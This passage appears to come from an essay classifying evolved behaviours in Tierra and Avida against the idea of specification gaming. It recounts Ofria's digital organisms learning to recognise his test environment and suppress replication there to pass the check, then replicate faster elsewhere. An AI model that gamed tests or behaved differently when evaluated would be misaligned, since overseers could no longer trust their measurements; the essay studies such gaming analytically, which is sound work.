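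Parasites are the clearest case of what Ray wanted. The parasite 0045aaa gains from a host's code, and the operating system correctly records its length as 45 instructions. It outpaces the ancestor only when the slicer's settings favour small creatures, but Ray chose those settings for that purpose, so the parasite benefits from them in the way he meant small creatures to.

Loop unrolling benefits a creature by reducing the work it does for each instruction it copies. This gain comes neither from an intended behaviour nor from exploiting the simulator's bookkeeping. Ray had expected efficient copying to evolve, and he was delighted with this example. His documentation calls 0072aaa, probably the same creature under a later name, "a phenomenal example of optimization through evolution" and credits the unrolled loop.

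#### Captured processors

The tests give slightly different results for hyperparasites and cheaters. Both take processor time from other creatures, which is a good example of the mutual exploitation Ray predicted. But the reaper's rule treats any creature that completes the steps of reproduction as reproducing itself, so a parasite moves further from death even when its processor has made a hyperparasite's offspring instead of its own.

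This credit probably makes little difference to the hyperparasite. It may keep the captured parasite alive a little longer, but the hyperparasite gains almost entirely from the parasite's turns, which it would capture under any rule for choosing which creature dies. The same is true of the cheater and its social neighbours. So it makes sense to treat the hyperparasite and the cheater as exploiting other creatures, with a small side effect on the records.

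#### Doubled allocation

0072etq is the hardest case to classify because the tests give conflicting results. It gains from a recorded size that no longer represents the length of its genome, as a bookkeeping exploit would. But Ray had predicted that algorithms would exploit the operating system, and he called the creature's doubled share of processor time a "separate adaptation". He did not call it a bug or suggest that it had spoiled the run.

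His use of the word "adaptation" is good evidence that he did not disapprove of the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether the behaviour exploited a bookkeeping rule, because biologists usually use the word for any useful inherited trait, which would include one that exploits such a rule.

We can't infer much about Ray's attitude from the later limits either. The minimum amount of copying before a division would have stopped 0072etq, but Ray aimed that rule at mutants that produced empty cells. His limit on memory requests easily allowed doubling. A stricter limit would have had other drawbacks. If requests had been limited to one and a half times the mother's size, for example, a captured 0045aaa could not have requested the 80 places it needs to produce a hyperparasite.

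A designer may also block a behaviour in one experiment and allow it in another. Ray welcomed parasites and distributed their code, and he wanted them to scramble genomes when he was studying evolution. In his ecological experiments he was studying populations of fixed types, so he prevented creatures from having daughters that differed from themselves.

The same is true of doubled memory. 0072etq was a successful result if the run was meant to show how creatures would adapt to a world in which memory brought processor time, but the doubling only appeared to succeed if the aim was to find faster programs. Ray presented the creature as even more optimized than the 22-instruction creature, but that ranking depends on its extra processor time. On a machine that ran nothing else, its loop would get no extra time and would be better without the extra subtractions.

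0072etq is best described as an adaptation that exploited a bookkeeping rule. It was an adaptation because of how the behaviour evolved, and an exploit because of how it used the slicer. Whether it was also a problem depends on the purpose of the run, and Ray reported no specific purpose that it interfered with.

#### The reaper's rule

Exploiting the reaper's rule would be much like doubled allocation, but the case remains hypothetical. A creature that postponed its death by repeating memory requests or divisions would benefit from a record of success without doing more useful copying. Ray's limits on empty and tiny cells show that he considered them a nuisance, but not that any creature gained from producing them.

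### A case where the experimenter had a clear aim

Charles Ofria, one of the developers of Avida, ran into a less ambiguous case while studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Avida's organisms could execute their code faster, and so replicate faster, if they performed certain tasks. They could also evolve robustness, meaning that mutations harmed them less. Ofria wanted to study robustness by itself, so he tried to prevent any mutation from increasing an organism's replication rate.

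He set up the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. The system eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest, so replication rates should never have improved.

Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time, and that they had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The system let them through because they seemed not to replicate in the test, but in the main population they replicated faster than their ancestors.

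Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms kept improving. They began to use randomness in their environment so that they performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. About half of the organisms that performed a task half the time would pass the test and survive, and they could then replicate faster in the main population. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent as the experiment ran and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

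All four tests give the same result for this case. Ofria did not want replication to speed up. The organisms gained by affecting a measurement that determined which of them survived, and the measured replication rate no longer represented their rate in the population. Ofria blocked the behaviour on his second attempt.

The case also exposes a weakness in the argument that nothing can cheat a world without an objective. Ofria's organisms had no more knowledge of his purpose than Tierra's creatures had of Ray's. The test was part of an environment that killed some organisms and not others, and halting replication there was as much an adaptation as an animal's playing dead in front of a predator. But these facts don't show that the behaviour exploited nothing, because the organisms plainly defeated the rule Ofria had set up to keep replication rates from rising.

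The two cases differ in how clearly the experimenter stated his purpose and how badly the behaviour interfered with it. Faster replication made it impossible to answer Ofria's specific question, whereas 0072etq fulfilled Ray's general hope that creatures would surprise him.

### How other researchers classify these cases

Ofria's experiment appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes that Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many colleagues published in 2020. They group it with cases of misspecified fitness functions, in which evolution produces results that meet the experimenter's criterion as written but not as intended. Another group contains organisms that exploited simulator bugs.

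Tierra is also in the collection, but not in either of those groups. Lehman and colleagues discuss it under convergence with biology, as an example of digital evolution producing parasites and defences against them. That placement agrees with the four tests' results for parasites and hyperparasites, which gained from other creatures in ways that Ray welcomed. Lehman and colleagues do not discuss doubled memory, so it is unclear how they would classify 0072etq.

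AI safety researchers use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Victoria Krakovna's widely used list of examples includes Ofria's organisms. Tierra's parasites do not meet the definition, because Ray specified no objective for them to satisfy and was pleased with the outcome.

0072etq comes closer to specification gaming. It follows the slicer's rule exactly while defeating the purpose of basing turns on size, but a rule for sharing processor time is not an objective in the usual sense. Ray did not require long genomes or reward creatures for keeping the soup size-neutral. The behaviour counts as gaming only if the term covers any rule with a purpose, as well as objectives. Even that broader definition would leave out parasites such as 0045aaa, which used the slicer and the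 memory rules much as Ray had meant creatures to use them.
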